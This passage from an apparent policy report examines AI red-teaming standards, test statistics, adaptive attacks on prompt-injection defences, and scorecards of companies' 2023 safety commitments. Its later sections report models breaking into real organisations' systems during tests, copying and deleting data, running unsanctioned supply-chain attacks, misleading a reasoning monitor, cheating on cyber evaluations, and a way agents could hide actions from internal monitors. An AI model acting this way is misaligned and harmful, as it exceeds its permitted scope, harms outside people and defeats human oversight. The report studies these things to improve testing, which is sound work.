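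Testers and developers need to agree on what counts as a failure before the test starts, because people disagree about many of the answers that red-teamers collect. For example, testers often ask for bomb-making instructions, yet related information is on Wikipedia. Of the 104 papers in the 2024 survey, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that the survey classed as unacceptable in any context, such as leaking private data. If the criteria are set after the test, a company can read an awkward transcript and decide that it was harmless. Who applies the criteria also matters. In the Anthropic exercise, the crowdworkers both attacked the model and assessed its answers. In automated red-teaming, one model attacks, the target responds and a third model usually acts as judge, so the results omit any harm that the judge fails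 to recognise.

Companies published specific examples of harmful behaviour from only three of the six exercises in the 2024 survey. One of them released a full set of 38,961 attacks, and none disclosed its complete costs. Some secrecy is sensible, because a working method for getting weapons advice from a public chatbot is dangerous, but a company can still publish its procedure, the number of attempts and the failure rate. Feffer and colleagues proposed in 2024 that every report state at least the resources used, whether the exercise met the goals set in advance, what the company did about the findings, and what other evaluations it ran. In the 2026 survey they added the testers' instructions, without which they consider the results "uninterpretable". Reports should also list the serious risks that nobody tested, or readers may assume the model did well on them.

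Finally, someone has to decide which results delay or stop a release. Majumdar and colleagues call red-teaming "performative" when a company has no process for turning findings into fixes and checking that they work. In the 2024 survey, most of the flaws that outside researchers reported in the models persisted. OpenAI gave one of the better responses. Researchers who had made ChatGPT reveal its training data told OpenAI about the flaw, and OpenAI made the attack harder only after they published it 90 days later.

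### How much guidance existed by late 2026

NIST released a first draft of guidelines on misuse risk on 26 July 2024, the order's 270-day deadline. It was still developing guidelines for red-teaming at the time. A second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), followed in January 2025. According to NIST, it outlined voluntary practices for identifying, measuring and reducing risks, and a new appendix surveyed existing ways to evaluate models. NIST closed its consultation on the draft in March 2025, two months after the order was revoked. In December 2025, Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* still listed the agency as processing the comments, with no final version.

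NIST's AI centre has since begun an initiative to develop standards for agents, launched in February 2026 and focused mainly on security, identity and how different agents work together (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In October 2026 it published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) with the NSA and CISA. The ten voluntary practices address isolation directly: developers should build technical controls, monitor agents for unexpected activity, and verify that containment works before they resume after an incident. None of the ten headings covers testers' skill, the number of attempts or the results that should delay a release.

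Other public bodies also left important details open. In August 2026 the Trump administration finished designing voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities, but the official who announced this did not immediately say which metrics the government would use or how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out the practices that Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the UK government, considers most urgent. The institute hopes this work "could later inform formal technical standards" and does not seek to impose requirements.

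The Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers set up in 2023, acknowledged that year "a lack of clarity on how to define 'AI red teaming'". International standards bodies have published general guidance on managing AI risks. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) considers this guidance a strong foundation but less specific about agents that act over many steps. For reporting, the four items and the list of thirteen dimensions from the Carnegie Mellon surveys could serve as templates, though neither obliges a company to fill it in.

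Gekker and colleagues published their research agenda in July 2026, after consulting more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. The participants ranked specifications for top-tier security red-teaming, in which testers imitate the most capable attackers, as the second most cost-effective priority in AI security. Gekker and colleagues found that no general standard existed for these exercises. Their agenda covers the theft of model weights and research secrets and the sabotage of AI systems, a narrower scope than that of the 2023 promise. They say commercial teams can imitate most criminal groups, but no service can fully imitate a well-funded state.

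The paper recommends that a specification state how many person-years of expertise a company must pay for, what budget the testers get and which tactics they may use, including malware, deceiving staff and entering buildings. It should also set deadlines for repairs, for example two weeks for urgent flaws and four for high-priority ones, followed by a retest. The paper warns that vague guidance would let companies underfund an exercise and still claim to comply. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market. This is a reason for caution about the ranking, but it matters less for the finding that no standard exists, because a single example would refute it.

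### The 2023 promise, rewritten

Cyberattacks are one of the five areas in the 2023 red-teaming commitment. A version of the cyberattack part that an outsider could check might read as follows, with illustrative numbers that people with better data could improve.

1. The company will complete these tests before it first offers any model to outside users, and again before it retrains a released model, gives it new tools or lets it work unattended for longer.
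2. The testers will imitate a criminal with five years' experience of attacking networks, an ordinary paid account, $10,000 and four weeks.
3. At least six testers will take part, each with five years' professional experience. None will have worked for the company in the past two years. The company will pay them in full in advance and will have no veto over their report.
4. The testers will use the exact version that the company plans to release, including its tools. With the safeguards off, they will try to make it take control of any of ten test networks that an outside body has chosen. If it succeeds, they will try to get the same result with the safeguards on.
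5. The test with safeguards on will last 20 working days and include at least 3,000 recorded attempts.
6. The test networks will have no connection to the internet. An outside engineer will confirm this in writing before the first run, and any tester may stop a run.
7. A failure is any attempt in which the model takes control of a test network with its safeguards on. Two specialists who took no part in the attacks will decide this from the network's logs.
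8. After a failure, the company will not release the model until it has fixed the problem and the testers have repeated the full test without another failure.
9. Five working days before release, the company will publish the testers' names, qualifications and instructions, the number of attempts and failures, the fixes, and the areas that nobody tested. It may withhold the details of attacks that worked, but must state that it has done so.

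A journalist could check much of this from outside. A company that released a model with no report, or with a report dated the same morning, would have broken its promise. The promise also covers the cheaper model with new tools, which fell outside both of the 2023 scope clauses. The test with safeguards on would take six people 20 days. That is a small expense for a company that trains frontier models, although delaying a launch might cost much more.

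An outsider still could not tell from the report whether the logs were complete or how hard the testers had tried, so the company would need to let an auditor inspect a sample of the records. The ten networks might also be easier or harder to attack than real ones. Even zero failures in 3,000 independent attempts would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about one in a thousand. The company might reasonably object that a single failure is too strict a reason to stop a release, but under a clause like this it would have to argue publicly about a specific number.

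The rewritten clause is still voluntary, but a legislature could copy it into law almost unchanged and add a fine.

### Leaving room for surprises

The main objection to a clause like this is that a fixed procedure will miss failures that nobody anticipated. Amodei raised a version of it at the 2023 hearing, and Sinha and colleagues describe critics who fear that cybersecurity's rules would impose the wrong structure on AI while it is changing quickly. Spelda and Stritecky argue more generally that even a simple program can run in more ways than anyone could test, so testers always have to generalise from a sample, and that a language model is even harder to test because it accepts any text as input. Gekker and colleagues also warn that when auditors rely on a fixed metric, organisations tend to improve their score on it rather than their security.

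These are good reasons for a standard to require more than a fixed procedure. It can require a minimum set of tests, like those in the rewritten clause, and reserve further time for testers to follow promising leads. The standard should leave open what they explore, but it can still specify how long they have, what access they get and a duty to record what they find. Otherwise a company in a hurry could cut the exploration to an afternoon. Testers with open instructions and little time also drift towards easy targets, as the Anthropic crowdworkers did. Feffer and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a large crowd with open-ended instructions and generous resources might find a wider range of problems, though none of their six cases had tried this.

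Public exercises show what broad exploration can look like. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 exercise, run alongside a NIST pilot, that was open to any adult living in the United States. Its 457 participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser invent facts and a film guide reveal spoilers. Another exercise, run with Singapore's media regulator, looked for cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries and languages, where a developer's own staff could easily miss it. Such exercises are poorly suited to testing whether a model helps with biological weapons, because that takes rare expertise and secrecy, so small expert teams would still have to explore the gravest risks.

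The explorers' findings should count towards the release decision even if no required test covers them. Whoever maintains the standard could then review the minimum set of tests every six months, adding tests for newly discovered failures and dropping tests that had proved misleading. Amodei wanted a process that could discard bad tests. These reviews would provide one, and a company would still know which tests it had to finish before a launch.

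## How test conditions change red-teaming results

Two teams can test the same model honestly and competently and still disagree about whether its safeguards held. The disagreement can come from details that a red-teaming standard has to settle, such as the number of attempts and the attacker's skill. Researchers have measured how much several of these details affect the results.

### The number of attempts

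Two red teams can run the same test on the same model and report opposite results by chance alone. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a team that makes n attempts has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of seeing at least one success.

| How often an attack works | 100 attempts | 300 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 3,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |
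| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

Suppose an attack works once in 1,000 tries on average, and two teams each make 1,000 attempts. There is a 46% chance that exactly one team will find the failure, even if neither makes a mistake.

The same formula applies when a team finds nothing. If the true rate were 1%, a run of 300 attempts would come up clean only about 5% of the time. A clean run of 300 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean attempts, which is feasible for software but not for six experts typing by hand.

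Some tests are so long that even ten attempts are expensive. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model tries to carry out an attack from start to finish. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, a team would have had a 70% chance of seeing no success in one run and a 34% chance of seeing none in three. AISI also reported that the model completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. This average is useful because it includes the progress made in failed runs.

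*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of the same model doubled the score. Ten runs each are too few to be sure that the model improved. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 tries, which is better evidence of improvement because no earlier model had done so.

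The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but real ones are not. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly, four times each, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure. Nobody was attacking these models, and some model had already got each question wrong, so the scores don't estimate how often safeguards fail. But safeguards face a similar requirement, because an attacker may need only one failure.

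Kelly and colleagues found that about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on every run, and half from questions it sometimes got right. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Across all the models, 72% of the answers to that variant were wrong, compared with 3% for the other three. A tester who picked one of those three and repeated it many times would have found very few failures. A red team that sends one prompt 3,000 times therefore learns much less than one that sends 3,000 different prompts, although both could report the same number of attempts.

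### How to count a success

The largest public test of AI agents shows how the same attacks can produce very different headline figures. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the test, a competition held in March and April 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people tried to make agents break their operators' rules, for example by leaking private data or making forbidden purchases. The agents ran on 22 frontier models in 44 simulated workplaces.

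Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000, or about 3%, succeeded. The success rate was 12.7% per user session, in which a participant could try several times. It was 100% when measured by whether anyone ever succeeded, because participants eventually got every model to commit every kind of violation that the organisers had set. A company could truthfully publish any of these figures. The 3% rate describes a typical attempt, but the 100% rate matters more if a single successful attempt would be a disaster.

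The organisers then selected 4,700 attacks that had worked and replayed them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one try for each kind of violation, the attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of them. With ten tries, the figure approached 100% for most models. A beginner without these proven attacks would do much worse, but people share attacks that work, so a model's later users may start with them.

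The result also depended on how the attacker reached the agent. Violations occurred in 5.7% of sessions when participants typed directly to the agent and in 27.1% when they placed text in outside material that the agent would read. For forbidden actions, the rate rose almost ninefold, from 4.2% to 36.8%. A red team that posed only as dishonest customers typing to the agent would have missed most of the danger from third parties who plant text in documents that customers ask the agent to open.

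OpenAI's o3 model joined the competition late, and the paper warns that this may have inflated the success rate against it. One plausible reason is that participants had already practiced on other models for weeks.

### Attackers who adapt

Many developers test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 published defences with attackers who adapted to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For most of the defences, the original evaluations had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Against the adaptive attackers, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

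The developers of one defence reported that attackers succeeded 2% of the time on a standard benchmark. Nasr and colleagues attacked it in the same setting and succeeded 96% of the time. About 1% of the benchmark's fixed attacks got past two other defences, but adaptive attacks beat both more than 95% of the time. The most resistant of four filters that screen for malicious text failed 71% of the time.

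They also measured how much inside knowledge helps an attacker. An automated attacker beat a defence called MELON 76% of the time without knowing how it worked, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of its design. Keeping the design secret therefore helped a little in this case, but the difference was smaller than the one between fixed and adaptive attacks.

On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, while human attackers succeeded in all of them. The paper concludes that companies cannot yet rely on automated testing alone. That seems right, but the human figure combines the results of more than 500 competition participants, and a scenario counted as broken if any of them broke it. The human success rate therefore reflects the number of attackers as well as their ingenuity, and a company that hired five people could not count on matching it.

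Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with large amounts of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. Their success rates therefore do not measure how much time or money a real criminal would need. They acknowledge that filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers, and a defence that turns a minute's work into a week's may be worth having. A developer who tested a defence against amateurs and a researcher who tested it against experts could reach different conclusions and both be right.

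OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests, which try to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because both figures come from OpenAI's tests, they are better evidence that the model improved than of how often it would refuse real attackers. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of at least one success. The true figure could be lower, because a model may refuse some requests every time, or higher, because attackers learn from refusals. OpenAI also has safeguards outside the model, including monitoring high-risk users.

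Someone also has to judge whether an attack worked. Nasr and colleagues found that automated judges could be unreliable and could be fooled, so they checked every successful attack by hand. Successes in capability tests can also be misleading. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a recorded success does not always show that a model has the skill being tested.

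### One model, two verdicts

Two tests of GPT-6 Astra gave results that seem contradictory. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both models had broken into the institute's hardest cyber range in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. But in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved none of the Elite-category challenges.

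The results differed because the targets were different. AISI built a simulated company network with stronger security than its earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. Irregular, the red-teaming company, set tasks on real software and hardware. An official who read only AISI's result might conclude that the model could defeat well-designed security, while one who read only Irregular's might conclude that the best-protected targets were safe. Irregular's difficulty labels also need careful interpretation, because GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges but only 30% of the Medium ones.

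Three conditions made the attack in AISI's test easier than attacking a guarded company through the public product would be. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards engaged. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

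Under those conditions, the evidence is strong. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which implies, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78%. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) also notes that the safeguards were off, but a reader who saw only the headline would not know this, or that five hours was the time of the fastest run.

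Other conditions can make a model look weaker than it is. AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing power an agent may use changed its measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it could solve, and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. A company that wanted a reassuring result could set a low limit and still report its findings accurately. Anyone comparing that report with one from a team that allowed ten times as much computing power might mistake the effect of the limit for a difference between the models.

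Testers can also disagree about how a model behaves. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's description of the model as excelling at "respecting task boundaries". AISI reported in September that in its simulations the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Both descriptions could be accurate if OpenAI mostly observed ordinary work and AISI built situations that gave the model an incentive to overstep.

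### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, several tests harmed people who were not involved in the testing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment.

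In a later assessment, Anthropic described what had gone wrong and reported a fourth incident. One outside partner had built all the tests. In each, a model was told to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions did not state which systems the model was allowed to attack, and the safeguards were off, as is normal in such tests.

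Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

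Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. It also concluded that the models were at fault, because they pursued their tasks recklessly and ignored evidence that the systems were real. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, but it revised that view after a fuller investigation, which included re-running the models from points in the original records.

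Those re-runs show how little a team can learn from one run. The research model stopped in the original run, which looked reassuring, but when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points, it continued the attack in most cases. A team that had watched only the original run would have reported that the model recognised its mistake and stopped.

Anthropic's usual tests had not shown that misbehaviour this serious was possible. The company had never run a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When it later built one, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this case, so nobody knows how well the results predict what they would do to a real target.

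Safeguards made a large difference to the results. Anthropic found that the filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A team testing with those filters on would probably have reported no break-ins, instead of the several seen with them off. Another safeguard, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's statements that everything was simulated misled the monitor too.

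The search method also affected which incidents were found. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records and missed some that involved internet access. It discovered the fourth incident while gathering records for METR, the outside evaluator. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Some tests need a live internet connection, so isolation cannot be their only protection. In a separate incident described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online after AISI deliberately gave it internet access for a cyber test.

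### What outsiders find with deep access

Most outside testers can use a model but cannot see how the company supervises it. In July and August 2026, OpenAI gave two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, three weeks to test the system that watches its internal AI agents for misbehaviour. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) report that they could read the company's code, the monitors' instructions and internal documents, and that they interviewed about a dozen staff. They wanted to know how much of the agents' activity the system covered, and whether an agent could switch it off or get round it.

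METR found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system, including a way for agents to hide some of their actions from the monitors. Someone using only OpenAI's public products probably could not have found these, because the monitors were internal. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes. The exercise covered the system only as it stood on 21 July, so it is not evidence about later changes.

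A similar exercise at Anthropic had a milder outcome. METR (2026) reported in March that one of its researchers had spent three weeks attacking some of the company's monitoring and security systems. The researcher found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic then fixed, but none severely undermined the main claims in the company's published report on the risk of sabotage by its model.

METR was more critical of a different claim. Anthropic had argued in February 2026 that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on confidential material, that the company's report did not adequately support this claim. That does not mean the risk was high. Because METR had found no severe problem with the other set of claims, "METR examined Anthropic"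 would be a poor summary of either review.

Even with deep access, two people cannot inspect everything in three weeks, and their results depend on what staff tell them. Rein and Kaufman gave OpenAI their full findings in a 61-page internal report. The public has only a shorter account, which makes it harder for others to judge how serious the weaknesses were.

### What a rule-maker could take from this

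These measurements support Blumenthal's claim that the details of red-teaming are "tremendously important", but they lend less support to his preference for law, because companies and public bodies produced much of this evidence without being legally required to. Anthropic published an unflattering account of its own models, OpenAI opened its systems to outsiders, and AISI describes its work with both companies as voluntary collaboration. But such access usually depends on the company's consent. For instance, Anthropic's agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents runs for eight weeks, and both sides have to agree to extend it.

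A law could also lock in bad tests, as Amodei feared. If a legislature had required every defence in early 2025 to stop 98% of the attacks on a published list, several of the defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke might have passed. Their makers would then have had a legal certificate for protection that failed against anyone who studied it. A better rule would require testing by attackers who adapt, state their budget and level of access, and let the attacks change. None of these studies compared companies legally required to test this way with companies that had only promised to, so they cannot show which would do it more reliably.

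## Studies that score companies against their promises

Wang and colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford made the most detailed attempt to measure whether companies kept the 2023 commitments. They published it in October 2025 but used only documents that the 16 companies had released by 31 December 2024. By then the first seven signatories had had 17 months to act, and Apple, the last to sign, had had five. The scores are now out of date, since they describe a time when OpenAI's flagship model was o1 and Anthropic's was Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

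### From eight promises to 480 scores

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, which they call indicators, each tied to a phrase in the text. Three of the questions cover red-teaming: whether the company's own staff tested its models, whether outsiders did, and whether the tests covered every listed risk area. Scoring 16 companies on every question produced 480 scores.

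They collected blog posts, technical reports, system cards and policies, then used an AI search tool to look for documents they had missed. They ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis. This treated the companies equally, since each could raise its score by publishing more, but the only evidence was what the companies wrote about themselves.

Two of the researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. Slightly more than half of the final scores were yes, and two people guessing in that proportion would agree about 50% of the time. The scorers therefore got only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement, though the paper calls their agreement substantial. The whole team then discussed and settled the other 117 scores. The wording of the promises was a main source of disagreement.

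Companies earned 53% of the points on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. Average scores also varied widely across the eight commitments.

| Commitment | Questions | Average score | Behind the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% | Half of the companies had no flagship model that made sound or images, and got full marks by default |
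| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do; five published results of adversarial tests |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | Twelve did AI safety research; two showed that they empowered trust and safety teams |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | All 16 had joined a government consortium; two shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | Two covered every listed risk area |
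| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | None earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Bug bounties | 2 | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% | Only Anthropic described a programme to detect insider threats |

Wang and colleagues give the companies' score for model weights as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results, and the published version keeps both figures. The difference appears to come from Palantir, which received all three points by default because it does not build frontier models. The companies earned 11 of 48 points (22.9%) if Palantir's three are counted and 8 (17%) if they are not. The lower figure is better because Palantir did nothing to earn its points, and because only that figure fits the paper's statement that 11 companies scored zero. The overall average rounds to 53% either way.

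Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for red-teaming every listed risk area. Google missed it because its technical report did not cover tool use, Microsoft because its testing framework left out self-replication, and Amazon and Meta for lack of evidence on both. The stated reason for Anthropic's point covers national security, weapons risks, and trust and safety, but neither tool use nor self-replication. Anthropic may well have tested for both, and another entry credits it with publishing tests of autonomous replication, but the stated reason does not show that it met the standard Google missed.

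The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other companies. Membership earned two points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that exchanges information about risks. Leaving out those two questions narrows the gap only from 34 percentage points to about 30. All six members also signed in July 2023, so the effect of Forum membership is hard to separate from the effect of signing early. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the Forum, scored 37%, about the same as the companies that signed later.

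### One clause, from text to score

In the 2023 text, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with harmful uses of a company's products. The text does not specify what powers these teams should have, or whether a company without one has to create one.

To score this clause, Wang and colleagues had to supply the standard it lacked. They checked whether a company named a trust and safety team and whether its documents indicated that the team had enough resources or authority. Their description of the method uses "and/or" for the second test, but their detailed criteria require both resources and authority.

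The researchers then had to apply the standard to 16 companies that were organised differently. Google passed because its trust and safety team reviewed products before launch. Inflection passed because its safety team could block malicious users, although the evidence was a 2023 document, which could not establish that the team still had this power at the end of 2024. OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee, but it failed because its documents did not mention a trust and safety team. Microsoft, which had a responsible AI council, and Cohere, which had a Responsibility Council, also failed. Adobe, Apple and Scale AI all had teams working on AI ethics or safety, but the researchers found no clear evidence that the companies had empowered those teams.

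Two of the 16 companies (13%) therefore earned the point. A more lenient scorer who accepted any named team, council or committee working on AI safety or ethics would have passed at least six more, raising the result to at least 50%. Both readings are consistent with the promise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and question whether commitments this general are meaningful at all.

The researchers were more lenient elsewhere. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though its platforms encrypt messages end to end, which hides child abuse from anyone trying to find it. They had decided to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. But they scored the commitment to help citizens understand AI very strictly. OpenAI got no point even though it had launched a $2 million fund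 for AI education with Microsoft, because the fund's description covered AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations and impact.

### What the scores leave out

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Salesforce reported 19 internal and two external red-teaming exercises but scored zero on red-teaming because it published too little about them. IBM hired an outside firm to red-team its Granite models but got no credit because it did not describe how the firm worked. Nvidia earned the point for external red-teaming by taking part in a public challenge in 2023, although the model the researchers scored came out in 2024.

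This matters most for the security of model weights. The companies never promised to publish proof of their security, and a detailed description might help a thief. The average score of 17% is good evidence that outsiders cannot tell how well companies protect their weights, but weak evidence that the protection is bad. Meta gives away the weights of its Llama models, so the promise covers them only until release.

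The scores for public reporting are the most informative, because it is the only commitment a company breaks by disclosing nothing. Eleven of the 16 companies got no credit for publishing the results of adversarial tests, a specific item on the list of what they promised to report. Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple described such tests but left out the results. A company might still have a defence, because the researchers scored each company's flagship model without settling whether the scope clauses covered it. Meta, for example, could have argued that Llama 3.3 was not more powerful than the industry's frontier in December 2024.

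Some of the points awarded are as uncertain as the zeros. Eight companies received all four points for marking AI-generated content because their flagship models made no sound or images. Amazon also automatically received one point for marking audio, and Palantir three for securing weights, because those questions did not apply to them. These 36 points are about one in seven of the 256 that the companies earned. Excluding the questions that did not apply lowers the average score from 53% to just under 50%.

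The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anything. The researchers' automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed. Meta even earned two points for projects it had described in 2022, and Salesforce earned one based on a 2019 document. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, but they would have done that anyway to sell the models. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories scored higher because their business practices already fitted the commitments better.

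A better test would apply the same 30 questions to documents from before July 2023 and to similar companies that never signed. If the signatories had improved more than the others, some of their improvement could be attributed to the promises. Until someone does this, the 53% figure measures only what companies disclosed, and the promises could account for anywhere from none to most of that disclosure.

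### The bug bounties that met the wording

Several people scored the bounty promise and reached different answers, which makes it a good test of these methods. Transformer published its one-year check in July 2024, drawing on Zach Stein-Perlman's site, AI Lab Watch. The bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta met the promise's wording but excluded jailbreaks. This fitted Stein-Perlman's broader conclusion that most companies technically met most of the commitments but often implemented them weakly.

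Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft full marks for its bounties, and Google and Meta half marks. The half marks reflect how the researchers divided the question, not concerns about jailbreaks. They scored setting up a bounty separately from adding AI systems to an existing one, so a company that chose one option, as the commitment allows, could lose a point for not choosing the other. Counting either option as enough would raise the average score from 34% to 50%.

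The two assessments contradict each other about OpenAI. Stein-Perlman said that OpenAI's bounty excluded problems with its models and considered this a failure to meet the commitment. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points and credited it with expanding its bounty to cover "model issues". They cite an OpenAI page from 2023, so an expansion after Stein-Perlman's criticism cannot explain the difference. At least one assessor probably misread the programme's scope. A promise that listed which flaws qualify for a reward would have made such a mistake much easier to catch.

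Some programmes did cover model behaviour. By the end of 2024 Anthropic was running an invitation-only bounty for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many subjects. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) listed Meta's inclusion of catastrophic risks in its bounties as progress. So Meta's programme was broader than the one Transformer had described two years earlier, although the promise had not changed.

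### What the companies answered

MIT Technology Review was one of two organisations that asked the companies directly. It contacted the seven original signatories for the first anniversary in July 2024, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found that companies had taken steps on red-teaming and watermarking and had invested in safety research, but it found less evidence of progress on information sharing, reporting of flaws by outsiders, and public reporting. These findings largely agree with Wang and colleagues' own results.

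The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote to the companies in December 2024 and asked each to describe its specific efforts under each numbered commitment. Amazon (2025) replied in late January with a general account. It said it had tested its Nova models extensively in-house and had worked with other companies on red-teaming methods for weapons risks and deception by models. On security, it described how it encrypts customers' data, but not who can access its models' weights.

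Google went through the commitments one by one. Under red-teaming, it listed a $10 million fund for safety research and ongoing tests of its frontier models for election misuse, societal risks and national security concerns, but gave no results for them. For model weights, it said it trains and stores its models on its own infrastructure under its own security framework. Under information sharing, it cited another promise, its signature of the Seoul commitments, as evidence that it had kept this one.

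Both letters describe real work, and Amazon's suggests that some of the zeros were for work companies had done but not disclosed. Wang and colleagues had found "no relevant evidence" of external red-teaming at Amazon, although they noted in another entry that Amazon reported using it. But even the companies' best answers omit the facts an outsider would need to judge the tests, such as how long they lasted and what they found. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital rights group, told Transformer that companies had assembled "the trappings of really responsible AI development" without much of the follow-through.

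Companies have also claimed compliance in public statements, and Wang and colleagues rejected some of these claims. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations, but the researchers counted only non-public information. Their reading better suits a promise about dangerous capabilities, though the commitment's text doesn't include the word "non-public", so Meta's claim isn't absurd. Salesforce cited a bug bounty without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems. Wang and colleagues praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its actions beside each of its commitments, though the page is the company's own account.

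### Tracking the Seoul commitments

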